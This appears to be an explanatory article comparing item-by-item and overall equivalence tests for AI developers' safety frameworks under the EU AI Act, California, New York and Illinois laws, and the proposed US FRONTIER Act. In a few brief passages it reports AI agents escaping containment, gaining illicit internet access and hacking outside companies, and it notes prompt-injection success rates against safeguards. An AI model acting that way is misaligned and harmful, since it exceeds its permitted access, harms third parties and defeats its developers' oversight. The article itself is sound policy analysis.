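# Equivalence tests for AI developers' safety frameworks: requirement by requirement or overall

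## What an equivalence decision compares and what it changes

A safety framework is a document that sets out how an AI developer will find, measure and reduce severe risks from its models. The usual risks are help with building biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that act outside their developer's control. AI companies began publishing these documents in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve had done so, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. A statutory baseline is the minimum that a law, or rules made under it, requires on the same matters. An equivalence decision is an official finding that different rules, here the developer's own, protect the public at least as well as the baseline. The developer may then follow its own rules instead.

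Few AI laws yet provide for an equivalence decision. Most require developers to write a framework and follow it, but don't require an official to decide whether it is as good as something else.

### What frameworks and baselines contain

The core of most frameworks is an if-then commitment. In an example from the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to tightening security, restricting deployment and monitoring use in real time if a model could meaningfully help novices create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists nine elements that recur across the twelve frameworks. All twelve cover safeguards at deployment, some form of accountability, and a way of updating the document. Eleven cover the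 security of model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Only eight state conditions under which the company would halt development, and only seven commit it to testing that brings out a model's full capabilities.

Baselines have much in common. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026, finds four duties in all of them: have a framework, publish it, assess risks, and mitigate them. They differ on other duties, such as incident reporting and outside evaluation. New York's RAISE Act gives a developer 72 hours to report a safety incident. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, usually gives 15 days, but only 24 hours when someone faces imminent death or serious injury. Illinois requires outside evaluation, while SB 53 only requires developers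 to disclose whether they used it.

The central duty in SB 53 is to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how the developer approaches a list of topics. This duty sets the topics but leaves the level of protection mostly to the company. An equivalence decision needs more than that, because a framework can only be equivalent to a standard that is independent of it.

### Why a law might accept a company's own rules

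*Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982), a law review article on corporate crime, makes the classic case for letting a company substitute something else for the minimums a legislature has set. It argues that detailed government rules bring delay, cost and paperwork, that they can stifle innovation, and that the state cannot afford to inspect enough. In 1968, an association of American securities dealers inspected 45% of its own members; a year later, the federal regulator inspected 5.5% of the dealers outside the association. At one Australian drug plant, head office sent three inspectors unannounced twice a year, for more than a week each time, while the health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit.

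Braithwaite also borrows an argument about uniform standards from the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser. Each time a standard tightens, complying costs more while the expected penalty for breaking it stays about the same, so some firms stop complying. Tightening starts to do net harm at different points for different firms, and rules written for a single firm can allow for that.

None of this shows that a company will use its better knowledge for the public's benefit. Braithwaite sees the basic weakness of voluntary schemes as the fact that a company able to regulate itself may not be willing to. He proposes that the government require each company to write its own rules, which an agency then approves or sends back. An equivalence decision is the approval step in this scheme, and the agency may not approve rules that fall below minimum standards set in legislation.

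The part of Braithwaite's argument about expertise applies well to AI, since developers know things about their models that outsiders cannot easily find out. The part about inspection applies less clearly, because it depends on strong in-house inspectors and AI companies have written little about theirs. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded all twelve frameworks and gave seven of them 0% for the involvement of internal auditors.

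### Text, practice and result

An official comparing a framework with a baseline could look at the written text, the company's actual practice, or the resulting level of risk. A framework can match the baseline on one of these but not on another.

Text is the easiest to compare, usually through a gap analysis, a table that sets each baseline requirement beside the matching part of the framework and records what is missing. Stelling and colleagues did something similar, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria were deliberately aspirational, so a low score does not mean that a company is breaking any law. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that a company with good practices but little documentation scores badly, while one that defines capability thresholds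 scores well even if it has set them too high to catch a dangerous model before release.

Practice can also fall short of the text. xAI's framework committed it to sharing test results, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. The case of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex is harder. Fortune (2026) reported an allegation by a watchdog group, the Midas Project, that the model had reached the "high" cybersecurity level in OpenAI's framework and that OpenAI had apparently released it without the safeguards against deceptive or uncontrolled behaviour that the framework requires at that level. OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The dispute is therefore partly about what the text means, and it stays open until somebody with authority decides, which becomes the job of any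 official who accepts a framework in place of the law.

The result, meaning the risk that remains under a framework, is the hardest to compare. A company can write down a sensible safeguard, run it exactly as written, and still leave the risk high because the safeguard works poorly. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers who had ten tries at prompt injection, a way of getting round a model's safeguards with specially built inputs, succeeded about half the time. It adds that the effectiveness of current measures is often uncertain. Frameworks also rarely put a number on the risk a company will tolerate. An official therefore can't calculate the difference in total risk between a framework and the baseline, and has to estimate the result from the text, the practice and whatever tests of the safeguards exist.

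A baseline can also fall short in the results it produces. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of AI agents had escaped containment, obtained illicit internet access and hacked another technology company. State officials said the incident did not trigger SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A developer whose rules copied that law's triggers word for word would have matched the baseline but been no better prepared for such an incident.

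The legislature can choose which of these the official must compare. Braithwaite imagines a statute that bars a mine safety agency from approving company rules unless they guarantee better safety performance than the existing federal mining act. That is a test of result. For company accounting rules, he suggests a list of criteria that every set of rules must satisfy, which is a test of text. Regulators can hold mines to results because inspectors can count deaths and injuries every year. Catastrophic harm from AI can't be measured this way, so an AI regulator will have to rely on text and practice.

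### Compliance reviews and adequacy reviews

Two kinds of review sound like equivalence decisions but have different purposes. One is the compliance review. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a review in which an independent party checks whether a company follows its own framework. The reviewer takes the framework as given.

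The reviewer must often first turn loose commitments into specific checks. Suppose a company commits to keeping its safety case (a structured argument that a model's risk is acceptable) accurate after release. The reviewer might check that two named employees monitor it and that threats are reviewed every quarter. The evidence can range from organisation charts and board minutes to staff interviews, system logs and the reviewer's own tests of the model. Charts and minutes cost little to review and reveal few secrets, but they give only weak assurance about what people in the company do.

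An adequacy review examines whether the framework, and the way the company carries it out, are good enough for the risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which is voluntary and supports the EU's AI Act, has signatories do their own assessment of both at least once a year, under the headings "Framework adequacy" and "Framework adherence".

An equivalence decision compares a framework with the baseline, which neither the adequacy review nor the compliance review does. A company may follow its framework to the letter while the framework is far weaker than the law. A framework may equal a lax baseline and still be inadequate to the danger, so a finding of equivalence does not establish safety. A framework that a reviewer would call adequate may also fall short of a baseline that the legislature deliberately set high. A sensible official would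 want both reviews before deciding, because the adequacy review assesses what the rules could achieve and the compliance review assesses whether the company keeps to them.

### One developer, two answers

To illustrate the choice of test, here is an invented example in which a framework is compared with a baseline in five respects. A score of 0 means that the framework, if the developer follows it, protects as well as the baseline in that respect. Positive scores mean more protection and negative scores less.

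| Respect | Baseline | Developer's framework | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Required | Much stronger than required | +2 |
| Safeguards against misuse | Required | Somewhat stronger than required | +1 |
| Security of model weights | Required | Matches the requirement | 0 |
| Incident reporting | Within 72 hours | Only after 15 days | -2 |
| Independent audit | Every year | No yearly audit; resident outside evaluators instead | 0 |

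The zero on weight security means that the developer does what the baseline requires, while the zero on audit reflects somebody's judgment that a different practice is equivalent: outside evaluators who work inside the company all year are considered worth as much as an auditor who comes once. A gap analysis that looked only for the word "audit" would have recorded a gap. American states have written both the 72-hour and 15-day deadlines into law.

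Under an item-by-item test, a framework passes only if it matches or exceeds the baseline in every respect. This developer fails because its incident reports arrive at least 12 days too late, and nothing it does elsewhere can make up for that.

Under an overall test, a framework passes if its total protection is at least as great as the baseline's, even if it is weaker in some respects. The scores add up to +1, so the developer passes, having accepted weaker reporting in return for stronger testing and safeguards. Adding the scores requires the large assumption that a point of testing is worth the same as a point of reporting.

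One of these answers is wrong, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. If the extra testing prevents more harm than late reports cause, the item-by-item test has produced a false rejection, meaning it refused a framework that protects at least as well as the baseline. But other developers and the authorities may need those 12 days to stop the same failure from happening again, and better testing at one company may do little for them. In that case, the overall test has produced a false acceptance, meaning it approved a framework that protects less than the baseline.

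### What changes after the decision

The main effect of a positive decision is deemed compliance, which means the law treats a developer that met its own accepted rules as having met the baseline. In the example, the developer could report an incident on day 15 without breaking the law.

Usually the accepted rules also become enforceable. In Braithwaite's scheme, breaking rules that a company wrote and an agency ratified is punishable like breaking any other law. The invented developer would then commit an offence by dismissing its resident evaluators, even though the statute never mentioned them. SB 53 already allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, and no official has to find the framework equivalent first. The EU has a milder version that uses a shared code instead of a company's own rules. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*,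 companies may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission then focuses its enforcement on whether they adhere to it.

Vague drafting becomes a bigger problem when a company document is turned into law. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including a pause in development. That wording gives developers flexibility in a voluntary document, but it leaves a prosecutor with nothing to enforce once the document has replaced a statutory duty. Someone also has to check that companies comply. The advocacy group ARI, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), objects that California's law binds companies to their commitments but includes no systematic way to verify that they keep them, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's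 attorney general. The same weakness would do more damage after a positive equivalence decision, because the baseline would no longer apply as a fallback.

After a negative decision, the baseline still applies in full. The refusal does not make the framework unlawful or prove it unsafe. The developer can revise the weak part and apply again; in this example, a 72-hour reporting deadline would be enough to pass either test. Or it can give up on approval and meet the baseline directly. Its stronger testing (the +2 in the table) then stays voluntary, and the developer can drop it at any time unless another law holds it to its published framework.

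## How the EU lets a developer comply by its own means

The EU's AI Act already lets a developer meet a statutory baseline by its own means, if it can show the European Commission that those means are adequate. The rule covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. But the Act does not define "adequate" for this purpose, so whether a developer's measures pass depends largely on what the Commission compares them with.

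### The duties and the Code of Practice

Article 53 applies to every company that puts such a model on the EU market. The company must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds four duties for developers of models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. They must evaluate the model (including by attacking it to find weaknesses), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. Most of what a safety framework contains falls under Article 55.

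Article 55 states its requirements in general terms. Developers must report incidents "without undue delay", but the article does not set a number of days. It also requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity without specifying which attackers the defences must withstand.

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted, specifies much of this. Its Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments, divided into 32 measures. A developer has to file a first incident report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Its security has to withstand attackers including a team comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack.

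According to the European Commission web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that this voluntary code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. A developer therefore has three possible routes.

| Route | What the developer relies on | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | A technical standard approved at EU level | The law presumes compliance with the duties that the standard covers |
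| Code of Practice | The Code's commitments and measures | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but not conclusive evidence |
| Alternative adequate means | The developer's own measures | No presumption; the developer makes its case and the Commission assesses it |

Only the harmonised standard comes close to deemed compliance, and the Commission describes the Code as a temporary tool until such standards are ready. A signatory that follows every measure in the Code could still, in principle, breach the Act.

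### What a developer outside the Code has to show

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain how the Commission would treat non-signatories. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* points out that the guidelines are not legally binding but give the Commission's interpretation of the Act and will guide its enforcement.

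The European Commission (2025) places the burden on the developer, expecting it to report its measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and to explain how they ensure compliance with the Act. The guidelines suggest a gap analysis that compares the developer's measures with those in the Code, but they introduce it with "for instance", so a developer may explain its compliance in some other form.

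The AI Office may send a developer that stays outside the Code more requests for information, and for access to test its model, throughout the model's life. The Commission explains that the Office will understand less about how such a developer complies, and so will typically need more detail, including about later modifications. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission may reduce a fine because a developer has implemented Code commitments. The think tank interface concluded that the extra scrutiny would most likely make the Code the practical route for most developers.

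### Alternative methods inside the Code

A developer can use its own methods and remain a signatory to the Code. Under the European Commission's text, a measure is "appropriate" if it suits its purpose, whether it is established best practice or something newer. A signatory that relies on an innovative process must record its reasons and give them to the AI Office on request.

One of the chapter's recitals, the statements of principle that precede the commitments, concerns developers that can demonstrate "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" by alternative and more efficient means. The signatories agree that such innovations should count as advancing the state of the art and merit "consideration for wider adoption". Looking at outcomes is typical of an overall test, but this recital has little practical effect because it does not release the developer from any commitment.

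The rule on security has more force. The chapter lists 25 security objectives and pairs each with particular techniques. A signatory may replace a technique if the replacement achieves the same objective and the signatory justifies it in the model report it sends to the AI Office. For example, one objective is to prevent unauthorised copying of model weights to unmanaged devices, and the listed technique is access management with alerts. A developer might instead keep the weights on hardware that cannot export them. That could pass, but each objective has to be met separately, so excellent protection of the weights would not make up for failing to install software updates, which serve a different objective.

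The Code also contains a detailed equivalence test for comparing models rather than sets of rules. A signatory may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, usually one that has already been through a full risk assessment. For each systemic risk, the signatory must foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen and know of no difference between the models that could materially increase the risk. The model must also score no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, apart from negligible differences and minor increases that add no material risk. Because measurements can be wrong, the signatory must build in a safety margin. If the model passes, the signatory can skip some duties, including outside evaluation.

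The rule on going ahead with a model also requires separate tests. A signatory may proceed only if each identified risk and the overall risk are acceptable, so it can't offset a high risk of biological misuse with a low risk of cyberattacks. These provisions don't bind developers that haven't signed the Code, but they suggest how the AI Office, which works with them every day, may approach a developer's claim that its own measures are as good.

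### Adequate by the standard of the Act or of the Code

A developer that has not signed the Code might test its models thoroughly, but only with its own staff. The Code also requires independent outside evaluators, except where a model is similarly safe to an earlier one or where the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. Article 55 of the Act requires evaluation but does not specify who must do it, so in-house testing might satisfy the Act even though it falls short of the Code.

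The legal texts suggest that compliance should be measured against the Act rather than the Code. A non-signatory has to demonstrate compliance, which the guidelines tie to its "obligations under the AI Act". The Code can't define compliance if following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code took the same view in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, writing that the safety chapter specifies "a way of complying". The Commission can also give a code general validity across the EU through an implementing act, and that power would have little purpose if the Code's measures were already the minimum for everyone.

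A non-signatory will still find it hard to keep the Code out of the assessment. The Act's wording is so general that an official needs something more specific to compare with, and the Commission has already found the Code adequate. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the safety chapter in July 2025 as "a minimum standard of practice". The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, concludes that the Office expects developers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Taken literally, this is too broad, because the safety chapter is relevant only to models with systemic risk. But his firm represents developers before the Office, and his wording suggests that at least some practitioners now treat the Code as the standard to match.

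On the most defensible reading, the Act sets the standard and the Code is strong evidence of what satisfies it. A developer may then do less than the Code specifies in some respect and still comply, if it can explain why its model doesn't need the extra measure. The Court of Justice has read "adequate" in EU data protection law as "essentially equivalent", but whether the word means the same in the AI Act is untested.

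### What a gap analysis does to the standard

The invented developer in the previous section reports every incident within 15 days and tests its models far more than its baseline requires. If it stayed outside the Code and wrote a gap analysis, the incident-reporting part might look like this:

| Type of incident | Code's deadline | Developer's deadline | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 15 days | 13 days |
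| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 15 days | 10 days |
| Death | 10 days | 15 days | 5 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days | None |

In the rows on testing, the same table would probably record only that the developer meets the requirement. Because a gap analysis follows the baseline's list, it shows every shortfall but tends to leave out anything the developer does beyond the baseline. It has no row for a protection that the Code doesn't mention. The developer would have to argue for these strengths in a separate text, and the guidelines don't explain how much weight the AI Office should give them.

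Under the guidelines, a gap is not automatically a failure. The developer can argue that 15 days is not "undue delay" for a certain kind of breach, but this is much harder to argue for a serious breach when a document that the Commission has found adequate allows only five days. The developer can also argue that it warns the authorities informally on the first day and sends the full report later. That argument could work, since the Act's purpose is to get information to the authorities in time.

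In practice, a gap analysis is likely to push the assessment towards an item-by-item test. Each gap is an obvious subject for the AI Office's next request, and the developer bears the burden of answering. Many companies would find it easier to shorten a deadline than to defend it. This prediction is based on incentives, since there is no public case to check it against. The effect also depends on how finely the table divides the Code. A table with one row for each of the 32 measures would show fewer gaps than one with a row for every deadline and technique.

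A developer could not get a full overall test even if the AI Office ignored the Code. Article 55 imposes four separate duties and doesn't let a developer trade one for another. Very strong testing may persuade an official that a developer needs fewer safeguards, because both serve the duty to assess and reduce risk, but it can't replace incident reporting. The alternative route therefore allows trade-offs within a duty at most, and the invented developer's late reports would have to be defensible on their own.

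The AI Act has a more exact test for high-risk AI systems that other EU product laws also cover. The test comes from the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission may limit a requirement of the Act only if the product law gives "an equivalent or higher level of protection" on that requirement and the limitation does not reduce the Act's overall level of protection. Articles 53 and 55 do not set out conditions like these for a developer's own measures, so the Commission has more discretion and the developer has less idea of what it will accept.

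### Meta and xAI

Meta is the best-known developer outside the Code. It declined to sign in 2025, citing concern that taking part could harm AI innovation in Europe (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025), and had still not signed on the eve of enforcement (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Meta therefore has to show that its own means of compliance are adequate under Article 53 and, for any model with systemic risk, Article 55.

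Meta's published safety framework alone is unlikely to be enough, because it describes what the company intends to do, and the AI Office expects an explanation of how the measures a developer has implemented meet each legal duty. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring into compliance any models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, so a complaint about an older Meta model might come too early. Coverage of the case mentions no gap analysis by Meta, but Meta could have sent one privately, since under the guidelines developers are asked to report to the AI Office, not to the public.

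xAI chose a middle course and signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The guidelines allow this, but a developer that opts out of a chapter loses the Code's benefits for the matters it covers. The European Commission accordingly states that xAI has to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by alternative adequate means. Its safety measures fall under the Code, which requires a detailed report on each new model to the AI Office, normally by the time the model goes on the market.

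For xAI, the open questions concern documents and copyright policy. These are fairly easy to compare, because the Code's transparency chapter comes with a standard form and an official can check whether xAI has supplied the same information in another format. Meta's case, by contrast, could show whether a company's own safety rules are an adequate substitute for the Code's. So could the cases of DeepSeek and Alibaba, neither of which appears on the Commission's list of signatories.

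### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office gained 38 staff for its new role, as AP reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). It also appointed the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as lead scientific adviser and can call on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

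The Commission's first formal step was to send requests for information in late August. Mätzler gives the date as 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which is probably wrong because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August. One set went to developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked them how they protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The other set concerned copyright and training data.

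In an interview reported by TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later put the numbers at about ten companies for safety and about 20 for copyright, though Euractiv and Mondaq give more than 30 for copyright alone. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients. It is not public whether Meta was one, and the company did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked.

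OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code and still received formal questions from the AI Office. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the questions concerned incidents in which the companies' AI agents hacked outside organisations. The AI Office reportedly sent the requests after judging the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Virkkunen also told Euractiv that some developers had received no request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months. How openly a company shares information may therefore matter as much as whether it signed.

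Virkkunen said in the interview reported by TVN24 that, along with the requests, the Commission sent companies guidance on how outside evaluation should be done. This matters for the developer that tests only with its own staff. Article 55 doesn't mention outside evaluators, but the AI Office is now asking about them. A non-signatory may soon have to meet expectations that come from neither the Act nor the Code.

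A request for information is an early investigative step and does not mean that the AI Office has found a breach. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU, as Mondaq explains. No coverage up to 2 December 2026 reports a decision that accepts or rejects a developer's alternative means. There may be an unpublished one, since the Commission has to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The guidelines set no deadline for assessing alternative means and don't provide for a formal finding that they are adequate. A developer whose measures satisfy the AI Office may therefore hear nothing more, and would then have no equivalence decision to rely on if the Office later reached a different conclusion.

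## How American AI laws and bills use equivalence and adequacy

American AI laws use equivalence differently from EU law. California, New York and Illinois each let a developer follow a federal standard in place of certain state duties if the state has designated that standard as substantially equivalent to its own or stricter. These clauses cover only government rules, so they don't let an official accept a company's own safety framework in place of the law.

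The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, doesn't allow that either, but it would judge frameworks both against a list of minimum requirements and by an overall assessment of whether a model's benefits outweigh the remaining catastrophic risk. The three state clauses are enacted law, although the Illinois act only takes effect on 1 January 2027. The federal texts are all proposals.

### How a federal standard can replace a state duty

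*States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, finds the same steps in all three state laws. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. A developer that wants to rely on it files a declaration with the state. The state then deems the developer to comply with the corresponding state duties for as long as it complies with the federal standard, and a breach of that standard is also a violation of state law.

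Suppose Congress required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and California designated that rule. A developer then reports an incident on day ten. If it never filed a declaration choosing the federal standard, it has broken federal law but met California's usual 15-day deadline. If it did file one, it has broken both laws, because it gave up the state deadline. In return for filing, it has one set of reporting rules to follow instead of two.

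The clauses also cover federal guidance, which is normally not binding. A developer that declares its reliance on a designated guidance document can therefore break state law by departing from it, even though federal officials could not enforce it.

The state decides whether requirements are equivalent, and the developer can choose only whether to use that decision. Morrison Foerster concludes that the clauses leave state officials broad discretion, so the outcome depends heavily on how an official interprets "substantially equivalent". The incident-reporting rule in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a useful test case because a state might one day have to compare it with its own rule.

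The federal rule's reporting deadlines would be stricter than California's and about equal to New York's. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after it has good reason to believe one has happened, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The bill counts any loss of control of a frontier model as an incident, even if nobody is hurt. It would probably have covered the escape of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, which California officials said did not trigger SB 53. But the 72-hour reports would go to the US Department of Commerce, and a state's attorney general would receive them only after opting in. A state could find the federal rule stricter on deadlines and covered incidents and still object that its own emergency officials might learn of an incident late.

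An official who wanted to approve the rule anyway could call the difference in recipients too small to matter. The official would have a harder time arguing that a faster deadline makes up for the difference, because Morrison Foerster describes no provision for offsetting one part of a reporting rule against another.

The clauses are also meant to protect state laws from implied preemption, in which a court finds that a federal law displaces a state law even though Congress hasn't said so, for instance because the two conflict. Morrison Foerster argues that a state law is less likely to be preempted if it already allows for an equivalent federal standard. Congress has not yet passed a comprehensive AI law, so for now the clauses mainly prepare for one.

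### What Illinois adds

The clauses in California and New York cover only incident reporting, so a developer there can't use a federal standard to replace its duty to publish and follow a framework, even if the federal requirements are much stricter. Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, lets a federal standard replace its framework duties and its yearly independent audit requirement as well as incident reporting. The framework and audit duties don't begin until 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so until then the clause can apply only to incident reporting.

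Illinois's broader coverage raises a problem that the other two states avoid. A federal standard might match Illinois on reporting and frameworks but require weaker audits, or it might cover only reporting. Illinois could require a single federal standard to match all three sets of duties, or let a standard replace whichever duties it matches.

The two approaches differ in how much relief from state law a developer loses when one federal rule falls short. Suppose a federal standard has equivalent rules on reporting and frameworks but doesn't require an audit. If the three duties are assessed together, Illinois can't designate the standard, and a developer has to meet the state and federal rules in full. If they are assessed separately, the developer can follow the federal rules on reporting and frameworks and comply with Illinois law only for the audit. Under both approaches the official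 applies an item-by-item test, since neither lets strict reporting make up for weak audits.

Morrison Foerster's two accounts of the law suggest different tests. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the agency must designate federal rules with substantially equivalent or stricter requirements for incident reporting, catastrophic risk mitigation "and" independent audits. Read literally, this means a federal rule must contain all three. The firm's comparison of the three states, however, says developers satisfy state obligations "to the extent" that the federal requirements are equivalent, and it refers to the "corresponding" state requirements, which sounds like duty-by-duty matching.

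Matching each requirement separately fits the clause's purpose better, because the clause is meant to spare developers duplicate work, and a federal rule on reporting alone would duplicate part of the state's. But purpose can't override clear words, so the answer depends on the exact wording of the enacted section. Developers shouldn't count on partial relief until the agency or a court has settled the question.

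A company's own framework could still matter indirectly under the Illinois clause. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to comply with their published frameworks. If Congress passed the act without displacing the Illinois law, and Illinois designated it, a developer that relied on the act and then broke its own framework would violate both laws. This would be true even if no official had found the framework itself equivalent to any legal requirements. The Illinois penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

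### Minimum requirements in the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. Its safety framework requirement applies to "large" frontier developers. A developer falls into this group if it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, over the previous three years, has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

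Such a developer would have to write, publish and comply with a framework covering nine topics:

- how it incorporates widely accepted practices for reducing risk
- the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- how it assesses models against those thresholds
- how it uses the results to decide on release and on internal use
- how it uses third parties to assess the risk and the safeguards
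- when and how it updates the framework
- how it secures model weights
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- how internal governance ensures that staff carry out the framework

So far the bill resembles SB 53. The framework must include "information relating to how" the developer does these things, so a developer could satisfy that wording by accurately describing a weak security programme.

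Unlike SB 53, the bill would also create an independent baseline for frameworks. Within 180 days of enactment, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to issue regulations setting minimum requirements. The regulations would have to address each item on the list, and the Under Secretary would have to review them at least once a year.

The Under Secretary would decide how demanding the requirements are. A rule that every framework must "describe its security measures" would add almost nothing, while a rule that security must withstand a certain kind of attacker, as in the EU's Code of Practice, would add a lot. Either way, the bill most naturally reads as setting an item-by-item test, because it requires a minimum for each topic and has no provision for letting strength on one topic make up for weakness on another.

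The bill also leaves some doubt about whether its fines apply to a framework that falls short of the minimum requirements. The fines for framework violations, up to $1 million for each violation and each day it continues, apply to breaches of section 4. The duty in that section to have a framework lists the nine topics but doesn't mention the minimum requirements, which come from section 3. The sponsors clearly mean to connect the two, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes frameworks as "conforming to the Sec. 3 minimum requirements". A court might well accept that reading, but adding a sentence to the bill would remove the doubt.

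### The overall standard of adequacy

The bill has a further test for "very large" developers, which over the previous three years have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A government-licensed outside verifier would regularly assess whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". This is an adequacy review, and the bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both.

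A catastrophic risk here is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons, engaging in serious misconduct without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The simplest way to apply the definition is to multiply each possible outcome by its probability and compare the totals:

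expected benefits > (remaining probability of catastrophe × harm from the catastrophe)

Suppose a framework leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a model will cause $100 billion of harm, which is an expected loss of $100 million a year. If the model's expected benefits are worth $5 billion a year, it passes easily. A second model with the same framework and risk would fail if its expected benefits were only $50 million a year.

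The more useful model would pass with any yearly risk below 5%, since 5% of $100 billion is $5 billion. Most people would find a 4% yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster alarming, whatever the model's benefits. A verifier could avoid this result by weighting catastrophes more heavily, and the bill may allow this, because it requires "consideration" of probability and magnitude but prescribes no formula. The bill also leaves open how to compare deaths with commercial benefits, and whether it matters if a model benefits some people and endangers others.

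Like an overall equivalence test, this standard lets strong safeguards in one place make up for weak ones elsewhere, but unlike that test, it doesn't compare the framework with a baseline. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could improve its result by making a model more useful, without protecting anybody better. It could also leave out a cheap and effective safeguard if the model's benefits were large enough. A finding of adequacy would therefore not show that a framework protects people as well as the minimum requirements do.

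### Passing one test and failing the other

A developer could have a framework that covers all nine topics, assess every model against a stated threshold for biological risk and bring in an outside assessor. But it could set that threshold so high that a model can give novices substantial help with a weapon and still count as safe, so the model gets only light safeguards. This framework would pass if the minimum requirements call for a threshold without fixing its level. A verifier who examines the remaining risk may well find that it outweighs the benefits.

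The reverse can happen to the hypothetical developer that has much stronger testing than its baseline requires but reports incidents only after 15 days. Suppose the company is very large and the minimum requirement on incident response repeats the bill's 72-hour deadline. Its framework then fails, and each late report would also breach the bill's separate reporting duty. A verifier could still find its mitigation acceptable, because good testing and safeguards keep the model's risk low and slow reports do little to raise the risk from that particular model.

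Under section 6 of the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer must meet every requirement that applies to smaller ones, unless the act expressly provides otherwise. A favourable overall assessment therefore doesn't excuse a failure to meet a single requirement, such as a reporting deadline.

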